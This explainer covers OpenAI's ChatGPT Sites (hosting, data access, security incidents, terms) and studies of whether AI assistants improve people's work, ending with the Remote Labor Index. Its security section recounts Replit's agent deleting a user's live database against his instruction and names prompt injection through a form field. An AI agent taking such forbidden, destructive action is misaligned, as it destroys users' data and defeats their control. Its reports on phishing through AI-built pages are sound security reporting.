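OpenAI announced Sites on 2 June 2026 in *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow*. It was a preview inside Codex for companies on the Business and Enterprise plans. An employee could publish a dashboard or a project board, but only colleagues in the same workspace, the company's shared ChatGPT account, could open it. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business*, describe the sites as lightweight "full-stack" apps, which run partly in the visitor's browser and partly on a server. OpenAI advised that anything much more complex than a launch tracker or a calculator might need a separate engineering project. Sites couldn't connect to live data, so if the figures on a dashboard changed, the owner had to gather new ones, perhaps with a scheduled task, and refresh the site.

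On 9 July OpenAI began a wider beta and let users publish sites to anyone on the internet. Pro subscribers got access first and Plus subscribers over the following days, but Free and Go users did not. Public publishing was unavailable at launch in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The terms OpenAI updated in November set a minimum age for users in the European Union, so public publishing is probably now available there.

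Most of the features that make Sites usable by a group arrived in September. From 3 September, owners could admit named people from outside their workspace without making a site public. *Building websites with ChatGPT just got faster and more collaborative* (Sood, 2026) reports that several people could edit and publish the same site, that owners could connect their domain names, and that ChatGPT could inspect a site's database. OpenAI also roughly halved the time from prompt to deployed site. At the end of the month, owners became able to schedule recurring updates. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* add that company sites could now use each visitor's connected accounts, for example to list the issues assigned to that person. In October, OpenAI added tunnels, which let a site reach a service on a company's private network.

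OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* describes the service as of late November. Sites is available on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Each site's database can hold 10 GB. Stored files have no fixed per-site limit, but overall usage and storage limits apply. Plus and Pro subscriptions include hosting, and OpenAI currently waives the hosting charge for Enterprise customers. Building and editing sites uses the customer's Codex allowance. A site can also host an MCP server, so ChatGPT can write a program, publish it and later call it as a tool.

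### The parts of a hosted site

According to OpenAI's *Sites*, a developer guide from the preview, a site's code has to build into a form that can run as a Cloudflare Worker. A Worker is a small program that starts on one of Cloudflare's servers around the world when a request arrives. It returns a page or some data and may then stop, so it can't rely on keeping anything in memory between one visitor and the next.

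Lasting information therefore goes into separate storage. D1 is a relational database, which keeps records in tables. R2 is object storage, which keeps whole files, such as photographs, and finds each one by a label called a key. A site that stores searchable uploads needs D1 for the description of each file and R2 for the file itself. Cloudflare probably runs at least some of the sites, since D1 and R2 are its products and OpenAI's terms mention third-party hosting providers.

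A small configuration file links the project to its storage. With invented values, it might read:

```json
{"project_id": "pottery-signup", "d1": "DB", "r2": "UPLOADS"}
```

The site's code uses the names "DB" and "UPLOADS" to reach the database and the file store. Secrets, such as the key that lets a site send messages through an email service, are kept out of both this file and the source code. The owner enters them in the site's settings, and the code refers to them by name. Someone who gets a copy of the source can then see that the site uses an email service but can't send messages from the site's account.

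### A sign-up page from request to live address

Suppose the treasurer of a pottery club, who has never programmed, wants a page for a weekend workshop with 40 places. She asks ChatGPT for a form that takes a name, an email address and a photograph of a recent pot, saves them, and sends a confirmation. Since the request involves both records and files, the site needs D1 and R2. ChatGPT writes the visible page, the Worker and the structure of the database, which could be as short as this:

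```sql
CREATE TABLE signups (
  id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  name TEXT NOT NULL,
  email TEXT NOT NULL UNIQUE,
  photo_key TEXT NOT NULL
);
```

"NOT NULL" makes the database reject any entry that lacks that field, and "UNIQUE" stops anyone from signing up twice with the same email address.

The treasurer tries the preview, asks for larger type and adds the email service's key as a secret. She then makes the page public in three steps. First, she saves a version, which builds the site and ties it to its exact source code without affecting anything live. Next, she deploys that version to a working address that only she can open at first. Finally, she checks the page there and changes its audience to "Public". After that, deploying a new version changes what every visitor sees, so she needs to save and review each edit before she deploys it.

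When an applicant presses "Send", the browser sends the text and the photograph to the site's address, and a server starts the Worker. The Worker checks that the fields are complete and that the file is an image of a reasonable size. It counts the existing sign-ups, stores the photograph in R2 under a random key, and adds a row with that key to D1. It then uses the secret to request a confirmation email and returns a thank-you page.

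This sequence contains a mistake that the treasurer would be unlikely to find in the preview, because one person testing the form alone will never trigger it. If 39 people have signed up and two more press "Send" at the same moment, both copies of the Worker can count 39 and add a row, which puts 41 people in a workshop for 40. To prevent this, the database should check the total and add the row in a single operation.

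Later edits can also damage the stored data. Suppose the treasurer asks for separate boxes for first and last names, and the new version replaces the "name" column with two others. If the new page has a problem, she can restore the previous version, but this brings back only the code. The old code looks for a "name" column that no longer exists, so the form stops working. OpenAI warns that publishing can change the database before the new version goes live, and that some of these changes may remain even if publishing fails. Sites has no built-in way to back up records and files together and restore them to a new site. The treasurer should therefore export the sign-ups before any change to how the site stores them.

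### Who can open a site and who can read its data

An owner can keep a site private, invite particular people, open it to a workspace or make it public. In Enterprise workspaces, public publishing is off until an administrator enables it and grants permission to the right roles, as OpenAI's *Managing ChatGPT Sites for your workspace* explains. Guests from outside must sign in with the invited ChatGPT account, and they can't edit.

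Anyone the owner makes an editor can read what is in the live database. Once the owner has published the site for the first time, editors can also publish new versions without further approval, and the code in those versions can use the site's secrets. An events manager who makes a colleague an editor to fix a spelling mistake also lets that colleague read every guest's contact details.

The audience setting controls who can open the site, but which records each visitor can see depends on the site's code. The pottery club's form has to be public, but its list of applicants should be private. If ChatGPT puts that list on the same site, at an address ending in "/applicants", making the site public also exposes the list unless the code checks who is asking for it. Not linking to the page gives little protection, because people can guess the address and software can try thousands of possible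 addresses.

Since September the treasurer has been able to ask ChatGPT what is in the database instead of building that page. But this brings the applicants' details into her conversation, and OpenAI may use such conversations for training if an individual subscriber has left the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on. An applicant could also attempt a prompt injection by typing an instruction into the name field.

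Sites that use visitors' connected accounts must stay private to a workspace. Each visitor has to approve the access, and a scheduled task can't reuse that approval when the visitor is away. Tunnels are more flexible and potentially more dangerous. A company can let a public site use one, but both the owner and the person publishing the site need a separate permission. Before granting it, the company has to work out what a stranger could make the internal service do through the page.

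### Hosting by Anthropic, Google, Lovable and Replit

OpenAI entered a field with several established products. By late 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude could publish "artifacts", small interactive pages with a public link, and some of these could save a limited amount of text between visits. This storage suits a quiz or a shared list better than a business with thousands of customer records. Google's AI Studio could build an app from a description and deploy it to Cloud Run, the company's general hosting service for developers. The user got a more powerful server but had to manage a cloud account and might face a bill that rose with traffic.

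Lovable and Replit are closer to ChatGPT Sites. In 2025, both built complete web apps from a conversation, with databases, sign-in and custom domains, and hosted the result. They are also partners of OpenAI, which named them in its June announcement, along with the website builders Wix and Webflow, among eight companies with which it was developing an "ecosystem" around Sites. For a buyer, the products probably differ more in who runs the database, how traffic affects the bill, and how easily the data can be moved elsewhere than in whether they can publish a page. A ChatGPT Sites user can have Codex export the source code, but has to rebuild the site manually from any exported data.

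### Exposed data

The main security problem with these platforms has been sites that expose private information to the public. The security company RedAccess reported in May 2026 that it had found about 380,000 publicly reachable assets on four platforms for building apps with AI. About 5,000 had almost no access control, and about 40% of those exposed sensitive data. That is roughly 2,000 apps, or one in every 190 assets.

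A smaller study in 2025 found a much higher rate. Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, examined 1,645 apps made with Lovable and found that 170, about 10%, let outsiders read users' data. In those 170, the visitor's browser queried the database directly, and the database lacked adequate rules about which rows each person could see. The apps looked normal to their owners because a missing rule doesn't affect visitors who use the page as intended.

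The two percentages measure different things. Many of RedAccess's 380,000 assets were presumably ordinary public pages with nothing to protect, which makes the share of leaks look small. Palmer examined only one platform, and his employer had a commercial interest in the result, although anyone could have repeated the test. Neither figure covers ChatGPT Sites, which launched afterwards, but both show that the mistake is common enough for a provider to expect it.

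Lovable responded by adding a security scan. Palmer objected that the scan checked only whether an app had access rules, not whether they worked. A rule that lets everyone read every row would pass. Testing the rule means signing in as one user and trying to fetch another user's records.

Agents can also destroy the data they manage. In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted the software investor Jason Lemkin's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones. Separation protects data better than an instruction to the model does, because a mistaken command during development then reaches only the test data.

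### Phishing and malware

Like other users, criminals value these platforms because they can make a convincing page in minutes and publish it at a legitimate company's web address without running a server. In 2025 the security company Proofpoint reported tens of thousands of Lovable addresses in malicious email campaigns. Some led to copies of familiar sign-in pages that captured passwords. Lovable responded by trying to detect malicious requests as users built sites and by scanning published projects daily.

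In September 2025, Trend Micro, another security company, described how attackers got around automatic scanners. They used Lovable and the hosting companies Netlify and Vercel to publish pages that showed only a test to prove that the visitor was human. Visitors who passed the test were sent to a phishing page elsewhere. A scanner that stopped at the test would find nothing harmful, and the test might make the page seem more trustworthy to a person.

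*A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing malware* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an attack that used OpenAI's own domain, which the security company Huntress uncovered. The attackers built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own name and instructions, and called it "Plus 5.6" to make it look official. It directed people to a page that posed as a security check and persuaded them to run a harmful command on their Windows computers. The command installed malware that could access their files, screen, webcam and microphone.

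That campaign used Google Sites, an older website builder, not ChatGPT Sites. It exploited people's tendency to trust a page because of the company name in its address, a weakness that would apply to both. OpenAI gives published sites addresses ending in "chatgpt.site", so a visitor could easily mistake one for an OpenAI page. OpenAI prohibits owners from suggesting that it endorses their site. According to OpenAI's *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites*, the company may use abuse detection and reviews to find harmful public sites. Anyone can report a site, and an owner who thinks a removal was mistaken can appeal.

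### How OpenAI's terms divide responsibility

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026), updated on 6 November, assign nearly everything except the running of the servers to the user:

| Matter | The user | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Content, including visitors' posts | Solely responsible | Does not act as publisher or promise to review it |
| How the site works, including sign-in | Solely responsible | Provides the service that builds and hosts it |
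| Visitors' personal data | Decides how to use it and must follow privacy law | Processes it on the user's instructions |
| Payments | Must use an outside payment company and handle refunds and taxes | Accepts no responsibility for them |
| Claims by third parties | Must cover OpenAI's losses and legal costs | Is covered by the user |
| Taking the site down | Can do so at any time | Can do so at any time, for any reason |

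The terms also prohibit sites from targeting children under 13 or handling health records protected under the American law HIPAA, so a clinic in the United States can't use a site to collect patients' medical histories.

Under this division, the pottery club's treasurer could be responsible even for faulty code that OpenAI's model wrote and that she had no way to read. Suppose ChatGPT did create the "/applicants" page without an access check, and a stranger copied 40 names and email addresses from it. The treasurer would have breached the terms, which forbid a site to "pose a security vulnerability" to its visitors. She would also have to answer to the applicants as the data controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. If one of them made a claim against OpenAI over the site, she would have to cover OpenAI's costs.

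It makes sense to give her much of the responsibility, because she knows what the site is for and OpenAI often can't infer it from the code. For example, a list of names might be confidential for a medical support group but deliberately public for a road race. She also decides what to collect and whom to invite. Web hosts commonly set similar terms, because inspecting everything customers upload would be slow and expensive.

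An ordinary web host doesn't usually write its customers' programs. Someone who rents a server has either written the code or had someone else write it, and can ask that person about security. With Sites, OpenAI both generates the code and hosts it, and markets the service to people who don't need to know how to do either. It told beginners they could start by describing a site in plain language and let Codex build the first version. The user who accepts responsibility for the code may therefore be the least able to assess it.

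OpenAI suggests some checks that require no programming. Before publishing, an owner should submit a sample entry, reload the page, and use a second account to confirm that only the intended records are visible. Those checks would catch a list of applicants that appears in the site's menu, but they would miss an address the treasurer doesn't know about, such as one the page uses in the background to fetch the whole table. To find it, someone has to list every address the program responds to and request each one without signing in.

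ChatGPT could do this if she asked, but she would have to know to ask, and a model that overlooked the missing check once may overlook it again. OpenAI is in a better position to run such a test on every site before publication. It already offers companies an automatic scanner, Codex Security Cloud, that looks for vulnerabilities in code stored on GitHub, but the checks it recommends for Sites don't include such a scan.

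The division of responsibility is therefore reasonable for a site's purpose and content, but much harder to justify for hidden faults in code that the provider's model generated. It also binds only the user and OpenAI. The applicants never agreed to it, so the law determines what a host owes them. OpenAI tells owners who collect personal data to explain how they use it, which the treasurer can do in a few sentences. She can also protect the applicants by leaving out the photograph if she doesn't need it and deleting the site after the workshop.

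## Whether assistants improve people's cognitive work

ChatGPT can build a pottery club's sign-up page in minutes, but how much that helps the club's treasurer depends on what she would have done without it. If she would have spent two hours collecting names by email, and describing, testing and publishing the page takes her one hour, the assistant saves her an hour. If she would have learned to program and built the same page by hand, it might save her forty hours.

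Augmentation is the change in a person's performance caused by having the assistant, compared with not having it. For person i it is

$$\Delta_i=Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$$

Y is a measure of performance, such as the hours a report takes or the mark an expert gives it. Y_i(1) is person i's result with the assistant, and Y_i(0) is the same person's result on the same work without it. Nobody can observe both, because writing a report once affects how the person writes it again. Researchers therefore assign the assistant at random, either to some people or to some of each person's tasks, and compare the average results with and without it. The groups then differ in other ways only by chance, which matters less as the groups get larger.

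The claim that assistants improve cognitive work combines four premises: people work faster, the quality of their work doesn't fall, the gain carries over from set tasks to real jobs, and people keep their skills. Each needs its own evidence because a lawyer could, for example, draft contracts in half the time but miss more errors, or draft them well but gradually lose the ability to spot a bad clause.

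### Measures that people mistake for augmentation

People may use an assistant because their employer pays for it or because it makes dull work more pleasant, so usage figures are a poor guide to whether it improves their work. Satisfaction is no better a guide, since a reader can be delighted with a polished memo that contains wrong figures.

Self-reported time savings seem to measure improvement more directly, but they require people to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

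The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, although the project hardly needed one. Similarly, the pottery club's treasurer would never have spent forty hours programming the club's page, so counting those hours as time saved greatly exaggerates what she gained.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew how badly people had misjudged their speed in an earlier METR trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from only two of them, and judged that both had overstated the change. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented.

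An AI system's performance on its own is also different from how much it helps people work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI sets for its employees. A model that falls short of that standard can still save someone an afternoon by producing a first draft, while one that meets it may save no time if its user redoes all the work as a check.

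### Early trials of speed and quality

In 2023 Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a random half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work about 18% higher. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) reviews this and other early work. In one trial, programmers with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished a task 56% faster. In field experiments, programmers' output rose by an average of 26%.

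*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an assistant in stages, comparing agents who had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 34% for novices. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

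Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with management consultants in 2023. Consultants who had the model completed 12.2% more of the tasks that suited it (Shen and Tamkin, 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*). The researchers also set a business problem on which they expected the model to mislead people, and consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to answer it correctly. The two kinds of task looked about equally hard. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the quality of the work still depends on whether the user notices the rest.

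Weaker workers gained most in several of these trials, so AI might also narrow the gap between people with different levels of education. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45, who each completed a business problem-solving task with or without an AI assistant. Without AI, the more educated group outperformed the less educated group by 0.548 standard deviations. With AI, both groups did better and the gap shrank by three quarters, to 0.139.

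The education gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the assistant had made the two groups' work more alike but not their abilities. An employer who sees only the finished work might miss the difference in ability until the assistant fails or gives bad advice.

### METR's two developer studies

The best-known result against the claim that AI makes people faster comes from a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Between February and June 2025, 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they already knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

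METR started a second study in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller or newer projects. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

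| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | A two-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 2 h 23 min |
| 10 returning developers | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1 h 38 min |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1 h 55 min |

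The returning developers went from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up, which suggests that the tools improved, that people learned to use them, or both. But only ten of the 16 came back, and both later intervals include no effect. METR considers the new data weak evidence of the size of the gain.

### Why refusing to work without AI biases the estimate

A trial can compare only the people and tasks that enter it. If S = 1 marks those that do, the trial estimates

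$$E[\Delta\mid S=1]\quad\text{rather than}\quad E[\Delta]$$

Random assignment makes the comparison fair within the trial, but people decide whether to join and which tasks to submit before they are assigned. By late 2025, more developers were declining to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

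Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six would take two hours each by hand, and AI would cut that by 10%. The other four would take five hours each by hand and one hour with AI. AI therefore cuts the total from 32 hours to 14.8, a saving of 54%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, even if METR randomises them carefully.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. This assumes that AI helps the developers who refused to work without it more than it helps others. Their refusal is weak evidence of how much they gain, because the developers in the first study also expected a speed-up and got a slowdown, and some people may now find coding by hand tedious. But if the developers who refused gain even somewhat more than average, leaving them out lowers the estimate.

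Other problems made the second study hard to interpret. METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some from working without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the recorded times did not always reflect work of the same quality.

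Participants can also break the rules after joining a study. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter instructions. If AI saves 20 minutes and 35% of the group without AI secretly get the full benefit, the measured saving is 13 minutes. For their main study, Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

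No alternative design avoids every problem. Assigning each developer to work with or without AI for the whole study would stop them from picking tasks to suit the rules, but even fewer developers might agree to take part. Giving everyone the same task also prevents them from choosing tasks, but the result then depends on whether that task resembles their usual work.

### METR's results since February 2026

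METR tried the fixed-task design in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

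Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so nobody had to agree to work without one. This also meant that the pilot measured the advantage of a newer model over an older one, which could be large even if the older one had helped very little. It covered a single task with a clear numerical goal, and AI is probably better suited to such work than to most.

METR also used internal data and employee interviews to study the pace of a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

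This is evidence of a gain in real work, but it compares Anthropic with its own past, so METR has to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders will find the reasoning hard to check.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) had addressed the same question in July, using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. With standard economic models, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that the same job takes no more lines. Some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate.

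### From set tasks to real jobs

The largest randomised trial in ordinary workplaces found a modest gain. Researchers randomly gave some of 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms access to Microsoft's AI tool for email, meetings and writing, and studied them for six months. In the second half of the trial, 80% of workers with access used the tool, and those who did spent two hours less on email each week and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

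Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week. If the 20% who didn't use the tool saved no time, the average saving for everyone with access was about 1.6 hours. Working less in the evening is a benefit, but it doesn't increase output. One person with a new tool also can't easily reorganise a job that depends on colleagues' meetings and deadlines. A firm that gave everyone the tool and redesigned the work around it might see larger changes, which a trial of individual access could not detect.

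*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

A team that writes ten updates a week and can review eleven would release only eleven if agents let its programmers write fifteen. A 50% gain in writing would then become a 10% gain in output. The gain may be smaller still if the agents' code takes longer to review. The extra revisions suggest that some of the time saved in writing comes from producing lower-quality work. A trial that measures time only to the first finished draft would miss this.

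Claude Fable 5 became unavailable on 12 June 2026 because of a United States export control order, and for about two and a half weeks developers who had used it in Claude Code mostly fell back on Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, Yining Hua of Harvard found that the amount of code these developers got accepted into projects barely changed. Adopting a coding agent had made a much larger difference than having the better model.

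That result may be compatible with the 1.8-fold advantage in METR's pilot because the measures differ. METR timed progress on one demanding problem, while Hua counted finished changes, many of which may have been routine or waiting for a reviewer. The outage was also short enough that developers could have postponed their hardest work until Fable 5 came back.

### Usage studies of agents

Few experiments on agents have a comparison group without AI, so much of the evidence comes from companies that sell agents. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares two products from Perplexity, an AI search company: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. Perplexity did the study with Harvard, according to the announcement on the site beSpacific.

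The researchers matched sessions in Computer with sessions in Search that opened with nearly identical requests. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. On the matched tasks, they estimated that completion time fell by 87%, from 269 minutes for a person using Search to 36 minutes with Computer, and that the cost fell by 94%.

These savings are partly based on estimates of how long people would have needed, so they depend on the estimation method. People also chose which product to use. Someone who types "compare these five suppliers" into Search may want a quick overview, while someone who gives Computer the same request may want a finished spreadsheet. The Search user might never have done the 269 minutes of work. Users expressed dissatisfaction 55% less often per request with Computer, but that measures their reactions, and an expert might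 judge the spreadsheet differently.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes how people use Codex for coding and other work. OpenAI employees wrote the paper with two business-school researchers whom the company paid as contractors. Weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. An automatic classifier estimated those task lengths from the requests, so the increase doesn't show that the results were usable.

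The median researcher at OpenAI produced more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many. Output tokens don't measure completed work, because they include failed attempts, intermediate steps and text that no one reads. Johnston and colleagues measured how people work with agents but did not estimate how much more they achieve. The users they studied are also unusual. Fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users in organisations and nearly everyone at OpenAI.

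Agents may help people most with work they couldn't otherwise do, which trials that measure speed tend to leave out. Quispe and Xu, who both have ties to GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, followed 5,346 programmers on the site. In the month a programmer first used Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About two thirds of the increase remained after the researchers excluded all the code Claude had helped write.

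Some of those programmers probably installed Claude Code because they had just started a project in an unfamiliar language, so Quispe and Xu do not attribute the whole increase to the agent. They also do not claim that anyone learned the new languages. A programmer who can produce a Rust application by directing an agent may still be unable to write one alone.

### Whether people keep their skills

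People who use an assistant may lose a skill through lack of practice, or never acquire it because the assistant does the work they would have learned from. Shen and Tamkin tested the second possibility in a study published in January 2026. Shen did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin is employed.

Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could supply complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%.

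The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes talking to the assistant. The comparison also understates the time AI saved, because four of the 26 people without AI failed to finish the second task within the 35-minute limit, while everyone with AI finished.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they used the assistant:

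| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

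Participants who asked only about concepts finished nearly as quickly as those who delegated everything, and scored much higher. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach. Curious people may both ask more questions and learn more from any method.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect extends to basic skills. Across three experiments with 1,222 people, they gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of problems and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, participants worked on twelve fraction problems and then three more without help. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

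Part of that gap came from a design flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions left 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the comparison group, which had probably lost more of its weakest members.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. These are the results on the final three problems, when nobody had AI:

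| Participants | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| AI group, all | 308 | 71% | 10% |
| AI group: asked mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| AI group: asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| AI group: did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

The solve rate fell much less than in the first experiment, by about one fifth of a problem per person, and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance. The harm was concentrated among people who asked the assistant for answers. They had done about as well as the others on the initial test, which makes it less likely that they were worse at fractions. But since they chose how to use the assistant, they may have been less willing to make an effort from the start. The pattern was similar in the third experiment, which tested reading comprehension.

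Both studies measured people right after a short session, so they do not show whether the effect lasts for weeks or disappears with a little practice. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same whether or not their answers were right, so participants lost almost nothing by giving up. An accountant whose job depends on a calculation has more reason to persist. The results are better evidence that people learn less while an assistant does the work than that they lose existing skills.

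AI assistants can also help people learn. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found evidence that customer support agents learned from their assistant's suggestions, and the agents' English became more fluent. The agents still had to handle each conversation themselves, which gave them much more practice than someone gets from pasting in a finished answer.

Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that companies' usage data can't show how common each outcome is. The data contain tasks and outputs, but a student who has mastered a subject and one who depends entirely on the assistant can submit equally good essays. Fan proposes linking the data, with users' consent, to results from tests taken without AI, and randomly varying whether the assistant gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. She does not claim that AI has already eroded skills across the population.

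### Images, voice and video

Nearly all of this evidence concerns text and code. Programmers, writers, consultants and support staff used chat windows, code editors or AI agents, and none of the trials isolated the effect of letting them show the assistant a picture, talk to it or have it make a video. Microsoft's tool also handled meetings, but the two-hour saving was in email.

Researchers would need to compare two versions of the same assistant to measure what another modality adds. They could randomly give boiler technicians either text chat alone or text chat with photographs, then record repair times and how many boilers failed again within a month. A photograph might save a technician ten minutes of description. It might also lead the assistant to misidentify a valve that the technician would have named correctly in text, and researchers who measured only speed would count the quick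 but wrong repair as a gain.

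## How much finished work assistants deliver on their own

A job is automated only when someone can hand over all of it and get back a finished result. A boiler technician who sends an assistant a photograph still has to repair the boiler. An assistant that draws nine tenths of a floor plan has helped the architect, who still has to finish it.

The automation rate is the share of whole projects that an AI system completes alone to a standard a paying client would accept. For N projects it is

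$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i$$

where a_i is 1 if the client would accept the work on project i as it stands, and 0 otherwise. The nearly finished floor plan scores 0. "Alone" means without help from people. An assistant that calls an image generator, or has another model criticise its drafts, still counts as working alone.

### Why mixed deliverables test breadth

Commissioned work often needs many abilities at once, whereas an exam question usually tests one and has a short text answer. For example, a tree-care company wants a 60-second animated advertisement and supplies only a recording of the voiceover. The assistant has to find when each phrase occurs, plan the scenes, draw them in one style, animate them in time with the voice and export a file that plays. It also has to watch the result for errors such as a worker's helmet changing colour halfway through.

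A serious failure at any of these steps spoils the advertisement, even if the assistant could pass a written exam on animation. Projects that end in 3D models, drawings, sound or web applications therefore test whether an assistant can combine its abilities and check the result in each format.

### The Remote Labor Index

The tree-care advertisement comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a set of 240 projects released in October 2025 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and they also collected some work from outside Upwork. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished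 work.

The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, including architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them and valued the work at $143,991. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the largest took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that need a conversation with the client or a team, and work such as search-engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. They also left out anything evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, which favours projects with something to see or hear. They keep 230 of the projects private so developers can't train models on them.

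Three people compare each AI deliverable with the brief and the professional's work, then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In the original tests the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was almost inevitable because nearly every deliverable failed. Two evaluators who each approved a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time.

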